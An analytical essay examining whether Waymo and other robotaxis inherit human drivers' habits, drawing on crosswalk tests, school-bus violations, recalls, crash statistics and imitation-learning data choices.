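Waymo's robotaxis have no driver, so anyone at the kerb can test how the software treats pedestrians. Geoffrey Fowler, the Washington Post journalist, did this in late 2024 at a marked crosswalk near his home, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour. In his video, he takes one step off the kerb and waits to see whether an approaching Waymo will stop. He tried to cross in front of the cars more than 20 times, and they stopped about three times in ten, according to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*

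Fowler couldn't work out what determined whether the cars stopped. They stopped only some of the time in heavy traffic, in light traffic, when he crossed with another person, and when he stuck one foot out. He could make them stop by darting into the street. *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* quotes a passage in which he wrote that they also drove past when he was stuck on a small median halfway across.

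About 20 attempts are too few to give a precise rate. If exactly 6 of 20 cars stopped, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate at that crosswalk runs from about 15 to 52 percent. Even this range holds only if the attempts were alike, and Fowler kept changing what he did. He also tested only one crosswalk. Some of his friends found the cars too careful on quiet streets, while others found them too aggressive around schools.

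Fowler acknowledged that many human drivers don't stop either, but he didn't count them. His test shows that Waymo's cars often failed to yield, but not whether they failed more often than people do. An observer would need to watch about 350 robotaxis and 350 human drivers at the same crosswalk to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between yield rates of 30 and 40 percent.

### Waymo's explanation and Koopman's reply

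Waymo told Fowler that its cars consider "signals of pedestrian intent", such as forward motion, along with the speed and proximity of other vehicles. It added that a car might not stop if adjacent cars don't yield. The company did not admit to breaking any law but acknowledged that its cars could interact better with pedestrians.

jmason.ie's *Waymos don't stop for pedestrians* (2025) quotes a harsher version of this statement from a social-media post, claiming that Waymo admits training its cars to break the law and says they follow "social norms" instead. Slashdot's detailed summary of Fowler's article contains neither the phrase nor the admission, so both are best treated as the poster's paraphrase. The reasons Slashdot reports concern what the car predicts and how it responds to traffic, and they don't show whether it learned from human drivers to pass pedestrians.

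Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fowler that the cars should stop even where human drivers wouldn't. He suggested that if they "conspicuously stop" for people standing in a marked crosswalk, other drivers might start doing the same.

*Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* (2025), which analyses how human drivers behave at intersections without signals, provides some evidence for this hope. Drivers yielded 75 percent of the time when an oncoming vehicle had yielded, but only 3 percent of the time when it had not. This doesn't prove that the first driver influenced the second, because slow traffic or a pedestrian already well into the road could have made both stop. By contrast, the drivers in the New Zealand stop-sign study copied only the cars that failed to stop.

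Waymo's condition about adjacent cars could be meant for safety. On a road with two lanes in each direction, a stopped car may encourage a pedestrian to step out while hiding them from a driver in the next lane. If that driver isn't slowing down, it may be safer for the robotaxi not to stop. Koopman's proposal is easier to defend where there is only one lane in each direction or no other car is close.

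At a crosswalk, the driver behind a robotaxi may expect it to keep going while the pedestrian in front expects it to stop. Some specialists in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* wanted cars to follow local custom, but that doesn't settle which of these expectations the car should meet.

### Three explanations and what they predict

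Fowler's results could mean that Waymo's cars inherited a human habit, but there are at least two other plausible explanations.

| Explanation | Prediction | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited habit: the policy learned from drivers who didn't stop | Robotaxis yield more often where local drivers do | Count both at many crosswalks |
| Intent prediction: the software judges that the pedestrian is waiting | The car passes people who pause and stops for people who keep walking | Vary only the pedestrian's movement, on a closed track |
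| Tuned trade-off: engineers chose how much delay to accept in return for caution | Yield rates change across the fleet when new software arrives | Count at the same crosswalk before and after a release |

Intent prediction and tuning can be parts of the same decision. Suppose the car estimates the probability $p$ that a pedestrian will cross in front of it. Let $d$ be the cost of stopping for someone who then stays put, and $h$ the cost of driving on when the person does cross. Stopping has the lower expected cost if

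$$p>\frac{d}{d+h}$$

If $h$ is nine times $d$, the car stops whenever $p$ is above 10 percent. If $h$ is only three times $d$, it stops only when $p$ is above 25 percent. A car that estimates a 20 percent chance that a pedestrian will cross would therefore stop in the first case but not in the second, although its prediction is the same in both.

Waymo hasn't said that its software does this calculation. But a car that uses a prediction to decide whether to stop needs some threshold. Engineers may choose that threshold directly, or the network may learn it from human drivers, in which case the car would have inherited their habit of passing pedestrians.

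### Pedestrians who pause

If the cars rely heavily on forward motion to predict whether a pedestrian will cross, they are likely to pass someone who takes one step and then stands still. A car travelling at 35 miles an hour needs about 41 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, so it must start braking about 2.6 seconds before it would otherwise reach the crosswalk. At that point, a pedestrian who has paused still looks like someone waiting. With hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs only about 17 metres. This would explain how a car that was not going to stop for a waiting pedestrian can still stop when the person darts out.

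Human drivers also brake for people who dart out, however, so that observation doesn't favour intent prediction over an inherited habit. A crash report submitted to NHTSA doesn't favour either explanation. It describes a Waymo that slowed for pedestrians crossing against the light, after which a truck coming from behind hit it. Most human drivers would presumably also slow for people who were already crossing.

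Fowler's experience on the median is harder to explain by intent prediction. Someone standing halfway across a road almost certainly wants to finish crossing, so a good predictor should have inferred this even if he was standing still. The software may have given too much weight to movement, or it may have inferred his intention but predicted that he would wait.

A robotaxi could learn from human driving to expect pedestrians to wait. Suppose a company has 100 recordings of pedestrians who step off the kerb and pause. In 75, the driver keeps going and the pedestrian waits, and in the other 25 the driver stops and the pedestrian crosses. A network trained to predict what pedestrians do will learn that someone who pauses has a 25 percent chance of crossing. That is accurate for the recordings, but the 75 people waited because the drivers didn't stop.

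If the car drives on because it predicts that the pedestrian will wait, the next pedestrian has to wait too, and the prediction is right again. The car could therefore learn the human habit of driving on from recordings of pedestrians, even if its driving policy never copied a human driver. To avoid this, engineers would need to have the software predict what the pedestrian would do if the car slowed down.

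### Comparing robotaxis with local drivers

In the data behind *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety*, human drivers yielded 44 percent of the time on roads with a 30 mph limit and 25 percent of the time on roads with a 35 mph limit. The robotaxis at Fowler's crosswalk, which is on a 35 mph road, yielded about 30 percent of the time, close to the human rate at that limit. But his sample is so small that its confidence interval includes both human rates, and the human drivers were observed at other locations.

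A better test would check whether robotaxis and human drivers respond to the same conditions. In the same data, drivers yielded 64 percent of the time at crossings with pedestrian signs and 30 percent at crossings without them. They yielded to about 54 percent of pedestrians with strollers or small children, but to at most a quarter of people on scooters or walking bicycles. If a robotaxi's yield rate varied in all these ways too, it would probably not be a coincidence.

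Even then, the car might not have inherited the habit. Waymo's condition about adjacent cars could produce a similar pattern by itself. Suppose a robotaxi yields to everyone unless an adjacent driver fails to yield, and that there is an adjacent car in 80 percent of encounters. If 25 percent of local drivers yield, the robotaxi yields in

$$0.2+0.8\times0.25=0.40$$

or 40 percent of encounters. If 60 percent of local drivers yield, the figure is 68 percent. The robotaxi's rate follows the local rate without any imitation in its training. Researchers should therefore look separately at encounters with no other car nearby. An inherited habit could still appear in those, but the condition about adjacent cars would have no effect.

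*Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (Elayan and Kontar, 2025) made a more systematic comparison than Fowler's, although in a different situation. It used overhead video of automated and human-driven cars turning left at intersections with traffic lights in Washington, D.C. For each encounter with a pedestrian or cyclist, it calculated the time to collision, which is the distance between the car and the person divided by their closing speed. The automated cars generally began slowing earlier and kept longer times to collision.

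Automated cars were less cautious in another respect. Elayan and Kontar measured the gap between when the car and the other person each reached the point where their paths came closest. Automated cars had more encounters per vehicle in which this gap was under 5 seconds. In 15 cases, an automated car entered a crosswalk while someone was still moving through it.

A car that simply copied the drivers around it probably wouldn't slow earlier and pass closer than they do. However, the video includes only 28 automated-car tracks, half of them incomplete, and Elayan and Kontar don't name the maker or describe how the cars learned to drive. Their results show that automated cars can differ from local drivers, but they can't rule out an inherited habit in Waymo's cars.

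Elayan and Kontar also found 23 cases in which a pedestrian slowed near a turning car and then sped up again. Nine involved automated cars. In several of these, the pedestrian hesitated even though the car made no sudden movement, perhaps because it wasn't visibly slowing. Human drivers often slowed near the stop line, which may have reassured pedestrians that the driver would yield. If a robotaxi causes pedestrians to hesitate and takes hesitation to mean they won't cross, it will pass people who would have crossed in front of a human driver.

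Anecdotes from San Francisco conflict. An 11-year-old told Broke-Ass Stuart, a local news site, that "sometimes the Waymos are the only ones that stop for me", while her parent said a Waymo had nearly hit them at a crosswalk. If the child is right, the cars yield more often than local drivers on at least some of her streets, which suggests they did not simply inherit the local drivers' habits.

### Waymo's more assertive software

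The best evidence that engineers deliberately trade caution at crosswalks against travel time comes from Waymo. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (June 2025) relayed a San Francisco Chronicle report that Waymo's cars had started to behave more like human drivers. For example, they would start rolling forward at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had almost cleared the road. David Margines, a product director at Waymo, confirmed that engineers had been testing various behaviours so that passengers would arrive sooner. He said that an assertive car is more predictable because it does what people "expect other humans on the road to do".

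Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported similar changes that December. One pedestrian told her that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had passed its front. Chris Ludwick, another product director, said Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. He wouldn't comment on particular violations, but said the cars' decisions involve trade-offs and traffic rules can conflict.

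Bindley later told KRWG (2025) that Waymo's cars used to let the other driver go first whenever two cars reached a four-way stop together. Now a Waymo that arrives first is more likely to go first. The tuning explanation predicts a change like this, which many people noticed in the same period and the company describes as deliberate.

Tuning may not have caused the failures Fowler recorded. His test took place months before the Chronicle described the change, when the cars still had a reputation for excessive politeness. They apparently gave way to other drivers at four-way stops but didn't stop for a pedestrian on a faster road. An earlier decision by Waymo's engineers could explain this, but the 2025 statements don't describe one.

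A software update could also introduce a habit learned from human drivers. If Waymo retrained its policy on recordings of more assertive drivers, the whole fleet would change at once, just as it would if engineers adjusted a penalty for delay. Margines and Ludwick explained what Waymo wanted from the change, but not how the company achieved it. Waymo could have made the cars more assertive by changing how its automated critic weighs progress against compliance with the law.

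Waymo is firmer about stop signs. It says it designs its cars to make a full stop, although Bindley relays a second-hand account of one slowing at an intersection without stopping. An engineer can write that requirement as a simple rule, but yielding to pedestrians requires a judgement about who is crossing, so both training and tuning can affect the result more.

### Why a company might not want its cars to yield every time

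In an analysis summarised by Scientific American, Adam Millard-Ball describes a crosswalk as a game of chicken. The pedestrian and the driver both want to go first, and what each does depends partly on what they expect the other to do. If pedestrians know that a car will always stop, they have little reason to wait for it.

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) studied 27 people who each made 20 crossings in front of a self-driving car. The model that best fitted their behaviour treated a crash as no worse than a 3-second delay. They can't have valued their safety so little, so they must have expected the car to stop. A human operator had to make an emergency stop three times. The pedestrians involved said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one.

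Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* predicts that people will learn to cross wherever they like in front of robotaxis, until city traffic gridlocks. Stopping also carries some risk for the car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymos. In six of them, another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian or vehicle.

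These are reasons for a company to tune its cars to yield less readily, but they are weak reasons to pass someone in a marked crosswalk. The worry about exploitation applies mostly to people who cross where they don't have the right of way. The law requires drivers to yield to someone crossing in a marked crosswalk, so a pedestrian who relies on the car to stop there isn't exploiting it.

### Zoox's recall and the Cruise video

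Cars from Cruise, a former Waymo rival, have also had trouble at crosswalks. The Frisc's *Cruise Robotaxis Were Banned From SF Streets* describes a video that San Francisco officials watched in 2023, in which a Cruise robotaxi accelerates towards two women and two children in a crosswalk, brakes briefly and then swerves around them. An impatient driver might do the same, but the video alone can't show why the car did it.

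In December 2025 Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, recalled the software in 332 vehicles. A spokesperson said that some of the cars' manoeuvres were common for human drivers but didn't meet the company's standards, according to TechCrunch's *Zoox issues software recall over lane crossings* (2025). For example, a car might stop in a crosswalk at a red light to avoid blocking the intersection. Other cars turned late and therefore too wide.

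NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) concerns Zoox cars that crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections. The recall began with a car that made a wide right turn on 26 August and stopped partly in the opposing lane. By 5 December, Zoox had found 62 unnecessary lane crossings, none of which caused a collision. The report doesn't include the number of times a car blocked a crosswalk.

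Zoox lists several causes in the filing: its software mislabelled double-parked vehicles, the planned route changed unexpectedly, and the cars made "poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic". The last is closest to the crosswalk example, but Zoox doesn't say that the cars learned it from people. A car designed to keep intersections clear could stop in a crosswalk for the same reason a person does, without having copied anyone.

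The recall is therefore evidence that robotaxis sometimes make the same mistakes as human drivers, but not that they learn those mistakes from them. It also shows that a company can reject a manoeuvre common among human drivers once it notices its cars making it. Zoox released a partial fix on 7 November and updated the rest of the software by 19 December, less than four months after the first incident.

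### Complaints and a near miss in 2026

*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, June 2026) summarised a CNN investigation of government records, police reports, complaints and videos. These sources described hundreds of incidents involving Waymo's cars, including alleged failures to yield to pedestrians. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. But dividing complaints by rides doesn't show how often the cars yield, because most rides produce no complaint even if the car passes a waiting pedestrian.

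Traffic tickets are no better a measure for most of this period. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo for an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a citation because the car had no driver (KGO-TV, *Waymo driverless car pulled over in northern California for making illegal U-turn*, 2025). Since 1 July 2026, California officers have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of AV noncompliance", according to Newser's *California Will Start Ticketing Driverless Cars*. These notices could show which crosswalks the cars repeatedly fail to yield at, but they will include only violations that an officer sees and decides to report.

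A near miss in San Francisco in late August 2026 shows that even a single encounter can be hard to interpret. Ben Fisher was crossing Sanchez Street with his two-year-old daughter when she fell in the crosswalk. He said a Waymo waiting at a stop sign began to move into the intersection as she stumbled, so he rushed forward with her stroller to block it. The car stopped about 13 feet away, according to *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026).

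Waymo said that its sensors had detected the pedestrians and that the car had stopped before Fisher pushed the stroller in front of it. Fisher agreed that the car seemed to have detected them and had displayed a yielding signal, but he hadn't waited to find out whether it would stop.

If the car did set off while the family was still crossing, that would resemble both the rolling starts reported in 2025 and what impatient drivers do. Either tuning or a habit inherited from human drivers could explain it. The car's record of its speed and position could show when it stopped. To find out why it started moving, investigators would also need to know what the software predicted the family would do.

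## Where robotaxis and human drivers err differently

Robotaxis sometimes fail at things most drivers manage, and they avoid many of the crashes that people have. These differences suggest that the cars don't simply copy human driving as a whole, but a car could still have picked up a particular habit from human drivers.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop-sign arm. Drivers must stop and stay stopped. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove down the other side past the extended stop arm.

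NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

Most of the known cases came from Austin, Texas, where cameras on the buses record passing vehicles. By 24 November, the school district there had documented 19 cases, according to an email to Waymo from the head of NHTSA's defects office (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In one, a student was crossing the street when the car set off again. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. The district's police chief, quoted in Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, said Waymo "respectfully declined to stop operating".

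Waymo said it had updated its software by 17 November, and in December it recalled 3,067 vehicles to put the update on record, but its cars kept passing school buses improperly. Austin had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News, and CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that at least four of them happened after the update. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. A Waymo passed another Austin bus on 25 March 2026, according to Audacy.

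Waymo had also tried gathering more data. In December it met the Austin district to review what it called "data collection of various light patterns and conditions", according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). An Austin official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers who get a ticket tend not to reoffend, but "the Waymos were not learning".

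On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began a review of whether the recall, which covered 2,895 vehicles, had worked. It said most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Austin's published counts don't show this, because 19 of its first 24 incidents were on record by late November. NHTSA therefore presumably has other reports. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. Later changes may have worked where the first fix failed, although schools were closed for part of that time.

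### Why the cars passed the buses

NHTSA describes the defect as passing a bus after slowing or stopping. A distracted or hurried human driver would more likely go straight past. Someone who has stopped for a bus has usually understood why, and waits. The robotaxis' behaviour is closer to the Tesla incidents in which a car stopped at a red light and then drove through it.

The recall covers software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, the release of 5 November, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. If the fault arrived with the August release, it was probably caused by something Waymo changed that summer rather than by a habit the cars had learned from people years earlier. But Atlanta's count of nine incidents starts in May, and the recall dates don't explain any that took place before 20 August.

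Waymo's interest in light patterns suggests that the cars had trouble recognising when a bus's signals were active. They might also have treated the sign on the arm like an ordinary stop sign, where a car should stop and then go when the way is clear. Waymo hasn't confirmed either explanation.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't enforce them, began looking into the Austin cases in January 2026. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes in detail one incident on the morning of 12 January, on an Austin road with two through-lanes in each direction.

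An empty Waymo approached the bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo's software messaged a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. Before the assistant replied, a fourth car drove past in the lane to the Waymo's right. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove on, and so did the car behind it.

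Six vehicles passed the bus, and the Waymo was apparently the only one without a driver. It had stopped when others didn't, and it went on because a human assistant answered its question incorrectly, even if an onlooker might have thought it was driving like everyone else. That was a human error, but the car didn't inherit it from its training. Retraining the policy on better driving would not have corrected the assistant's answer, though better recognition of the signals might have made the question unnecessary.

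### Whether people do better at school buses

Human drivers pass stopped buses too. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told CBS News that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year before the district reduced the number. He said he was confident that Waymo's cars do better than people.

The raw counts can't show whether he is right, because people also drive far more than Waymo's cars do. A fair comparison should use violations per encounter with a stopped bus, and neither count comes with the number of encounters. Peña says Waymo's cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country, but some of those buses may be moving or have their signals off.

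The counts do allow a break-even calculation. Austin's 24 Waymo violations took place over roughly half a school year. At 10,000 a year, human drivers would have committed about 5,000 in the same time. The two rates per encounter would then be equal if Waymo's cars made up

$$\frac{24}{24+5000}\approx 0.5\%$$

of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. If their share was smaller than that, they passed buses more often than people did. If human violations had already fallen to 5,000 a year, the break-even share would be about 1 percent. Anyone with a few weeks of footage from the bus cameras could estimate the real share by counting all the vehicles that met a stopped bus, including those that waited.

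Until someone does, the school-bus case is good evidence that Waymo's cars can fail in an unusual way, but it doesn't show that they fail more often than people. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman raises a question that doesn't depend on the human rate: what criteria should a company use to decide whether to keep operating when it has proof that its software is breaking the rules of the road?

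### Closed roads and dark traffic lights

Waymo's cars also entered closed construction zones at least 13 times within five weeks in the spring of 2026, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. In the first case, in Phoenix, a car entered a ramp despite a sign closing it, and other cars later drove into active construction lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles over the problem that June. Recordings of human driving probably contain very few trips into closed construction zones, so the cars seem unlikely to have learned this from people. They may have failed to recognise the signs and cones, or relied on a map that showed the road as open.

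During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked other vehicles, as Lung and Carlson also reported. California drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, and most can get through one. In this case the cars erred by being more cautious than human drivers.

### Crashes that Waymo's cars avoid

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its crashes and those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo estimates how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault. The largest categories of crash in which someone reported an injury look like this:

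| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Involving a single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Lateral, between vehicles (such as a sideswipe) | 68 | 12 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

The human figures come from police reports and official mileage in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would fall from 93 to about 63, which is still nine times Waymo's seven.

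Waymo has an obvious interest in the result. It supplies the mileage, and its own researchers developed the method. They published it in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, most recently in a paper that covered 56.7 million miles and reported 92 percent fewer pedestrian injury crashes. The newer totals use the same method, but Waymo posts them directly on its website. Outsiders can check much of the work, because companies must report crashes to NHTSA and Waymo lists the ones it counted. Analysts still see limits in the data, including that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

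The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, compared the crash rates of driverless Waymo cars and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. *Rise of the machines*, a preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), describes the method. The three researchers read the description of every reported crash and kept only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, so that trivial scrapes wouldn't count against the cars. This left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reported a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers.

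Waymo's advantage varied between cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4 percent higher, though Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the overall human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, so the Austin result means little. IIHS judged the crashes independently but relied on Waymo's mileage and on the companies' own descriptions of the crashes.

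Robotaxis and human drivers differ in the kinds of crashes they have as well as the number. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo only 40 percent less often than they hit human-driven cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) looked at the mix of crashes across all the companies that report to NHTSA, which requires no mileage data but can't show who crashes more often. For every 100 rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit a driverless car, there were about 12 in which the driverless car hit another vehicle. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

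Jang also found that single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path did too. The language model he used to classify the crash descriptions identified the type correctly 74 percent of the time. Checking the results against other fields in the reports strengthened the finding on single-vehicle crashes but left the one on turning crashes less certain.

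The cars run off the road and into the car ahead less often than people do, whereas we would expect similar rates if they had inherited human drivers' faults. This fits the earlier prediction that lapses average out when a policy learns from many drivers. But it is weak support for that prediction, because a car programmed entirely by hand would also avoid crashes caused by drunk driving or phone use.

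### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a line of traffic and run into the road between that car and a large SUV. She reported minor injuries. Waymo said that its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6. A model that Waymo describes as peer-reviewed predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14.

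One objection is that a careful driver wouldn't have been going 17 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the collision into whether the car had shown "appropriate caution". According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), it was drop-off time, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The car was within the 25 mph speed limit there, but according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), it had left a 15 mph zone only about 40 feet earlier.

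Some rough arithmetic shows how much the approach speed matters. A car that brakes with deceleration $a$ over a distance $d$ slows from $v_0$ to $v$ according to

$$v^2=v_0^2-2ad$$

Braking from 17 to 6 miles an hour reduces the square of the speed by 253. The square of 15 is only 225, so a Waymo braking equally hard over the same distance from 15 would have stopped before reaching her. Waymo's model driver, who slows from 17 to 14, reduces the square by only 93 and would have stopped in time from about 9 or 10 miles an hour. An ordinary person driving past the school at that speed would have done better than the Waymo, despite reacting more slowly.

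The calculation assumes that the girl would have appeared at the same distance from the car, but a small change in timing could have put either of them somewhere else. Even so, the collision shows why Waymo and NHTSA could reach different conclusions. Waymo compares how the car and a person would react once the child appears, presumably from the same starting speed, while NHTSA is asking about that starting speed.

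Many people also drive past schools faster than a very careful driver would, so the car may have learned its approach speed from them. Engineers may just as well have set that speed with the posted limit in mind. Neither agency says in its account which happened.

### How a habit can survive a low crash rate

Injuries depend on how often a driver does something risky, how often that risk turns into an emergency, and how often the driver then fails to avoid a collision. A robotaxi can share a risky habit with human drivers and still injure far fewer people, because it is better at avoiding a collision once an emergency begins.

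In an invented example, human drivers and robotaxis both drive past 70 percent of the pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk, and one in 10,000 of those pedestrians steps out as the vehicle arrives. Human drivers fail to stop or swerve in time in one of every five such emergencies, and robotaxis in one of every 50. For every million waiting pedestrians, each group passes 700,000 and faces 70 emergencies. The human drivers injure 14 people and the robotaxis one or two. The robotaxis therefore injure 90 percent fewer people, even though they fail to yield just as often.

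Several features of Waymo's cars could produce this result whatever the policy learned from people. The sensors cover every direction at once, and the software doesn't get tired. The onboard layer that checks each path could reject paths that lead to a collision but still let the car drive past a pedestrian at the kerb. The cars could therefore have inherited the behaviour Fowler saw at his crosswalk and still have hurt only seven pedestrians in 271 million miles.

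Crash records also leave out most of what bothers people about a driving habit. According to Peña, none of the Austin school-bus incidents under investigation in January 2026 involved a collision, so none would add to the crash totals. Incidents where a parent jumps back from a crosswalk or a pedestrian waits while several robotaxis go by aren't counted either.

The human benchmark is also an average that includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers. Waymo says it can't easily calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people, because nobody records how many miles they drive. The people whose driving Waymo recorded were probably closer to that group than to the average. A policy that copied them perfectly, habits included, would already crash less than the public does.

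## Changing the training data

If a company's cars have picked up a human mistake, its engineers can change the demonstrations or the training objective. Changing one at a time helps to show which caused the mistake. To test for an inherited error, the engineers correct the demonstrations and retrain the policy with the same objective. They then test the objective by changing it and retraining on the original demonstrations.

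If only one change removes the error, whether better demonstrations or a new objective, then whatever it replaced was the cause. If either change is enough on its own, the error depended on both the old data and the old objective, and the company can choose the cheaper or more reliable repair. If neither works, the cause may lie elsewhere, for example in the perception software.

The first half is easy to pass on paper. In the earlier example of 1,000 passes at a stop sign, 200 drivers stopped and 800 rolled through at 5 miles an hour. If engineers replace every roll with a full stop, the policy stops every time, whichever loss they use. But if they find and delete only 700 of the 800 rolls, a third of the remaining 300 passes are still rolls. A policy trained on squared error then crosses at about 1.7 miles an hour. A policy that samples its actions will roll through a third of the time,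 and one that takes the likeliest action always stops. How clean the data must be therefore depends on the loss and on how the policy chooses its actions.

### Tesla's graded clips

Tesla's engineers have argued that a company can avoid human mistakes by choosing its recordings well. Dhaval Shroff told Walter Isaacson that the network would not merely match the average driver, "because we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". According to Isaacson's account, quoted on Philip Greenspun's blog, labellers in 2022 and 2023 watched video from customers' cars and graded the driving. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do", and Tesla trained the network on the videos that showed such driving. The team found that the network did not work well with fewer than a million clips.

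If the grading worked perfectly, the cars would inherit only the errors of Tesla's best drivers. But Musk said Tesla made a correction for stop signs, which suggests that rolling stops got through. The Uber standard may be part of the reason. Few passengers would take a star off a smooth, prompt and comfortable ride for a rolling stop at an empty junction, so labellers who followed Musk's instruction would have been judging by custom more than by law.

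### How few full stops there are

On one reading of Tesla's unpublished figure, drivers come to a full stop at only 0.5 percent of the stop signs they pass. A million recorded passes would then contain 5,000 full stops, which have to cover night, rain, half-hidden signs and every kind of junction.

A large fleet can collect more examples of full stops. Tesla had almost two million cars on the road at the time. If each passed five stop signs a day, the fleet would make 50,000 full stops daily and a million in 20 days. Engineers could find these stops automatically from each car's speed record. Scarcity is a more serious problem for a company that has a small fleet or relies on people to pick out good clips.

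Let $s$ be the share of passes that are full stops and $m$ the share of rolls that graders wrongly accept. If the graders keep every full stop, stops outnumber rolls in the accepted clips only when

$$m<\frac{s}{1-s}$$

When $s$ is 30 percent, the graders need to reject just over 57 percent of the rolls. When $s$ is 0.5 percent, they need to reject about 99.5 percent, which is hard to do by eye.

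Engineers can also give rare behaviour more weight. Counting a recording ten times in the average loss has the same effect as adding nine copies of it to the training data. In *RedLight-VLA*, Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) gave up to 15 times the normal weight to hard braking, which made up about 1.5 percent of frames, and to setting off from rest, which made up about 2.8 percent. They also trained the network to report the state of the traffic light and the position of the stop line.

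With both the weighting and the extra reporting task, the planned path crossed the line in 6.8 percent of red-light cases, down from 7.3 percent, while false stops at green lights rose from 3.2 to 3.9 percent. The reporting task alone also lowered the red-light figure to 6.8 percent, and the team did not test the weighting alone on this measure, so the results give no evidence that weighting reduced violations. The measure counts only cases in which the human driver stayed behind the line, so the violations were failures to copy the driver correctly. Sudhakar and colleagues add that a policy can't produce behaviour missing from the recordings, however engineers weight them.

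### Why the remaining drivers stopped

In Feest's Berkeley counts, drivers who met cross traffic made up only 16 percent of the total but about half of those who stopped fully. Others may have stopped because they had passengers or saw a police car. Recordings filtered for full stops would therefore contain an unusually high share of busy junctions.

This does no harm if the filter removes every roll, because the policy then sees only full stops, even at empty junctions. It matters when the filter is imperfect. Suppose graders keep all the full stops in Feest's data and wrongly accept 20 percent of the other passes. Full stops would then make up about 95 percent of the accepted passes with cross traffic, but only about 45 percent of those without it. The graders would have removed most of the bad examples, but a policy that picks the more common action would still stop only for cross traffic.

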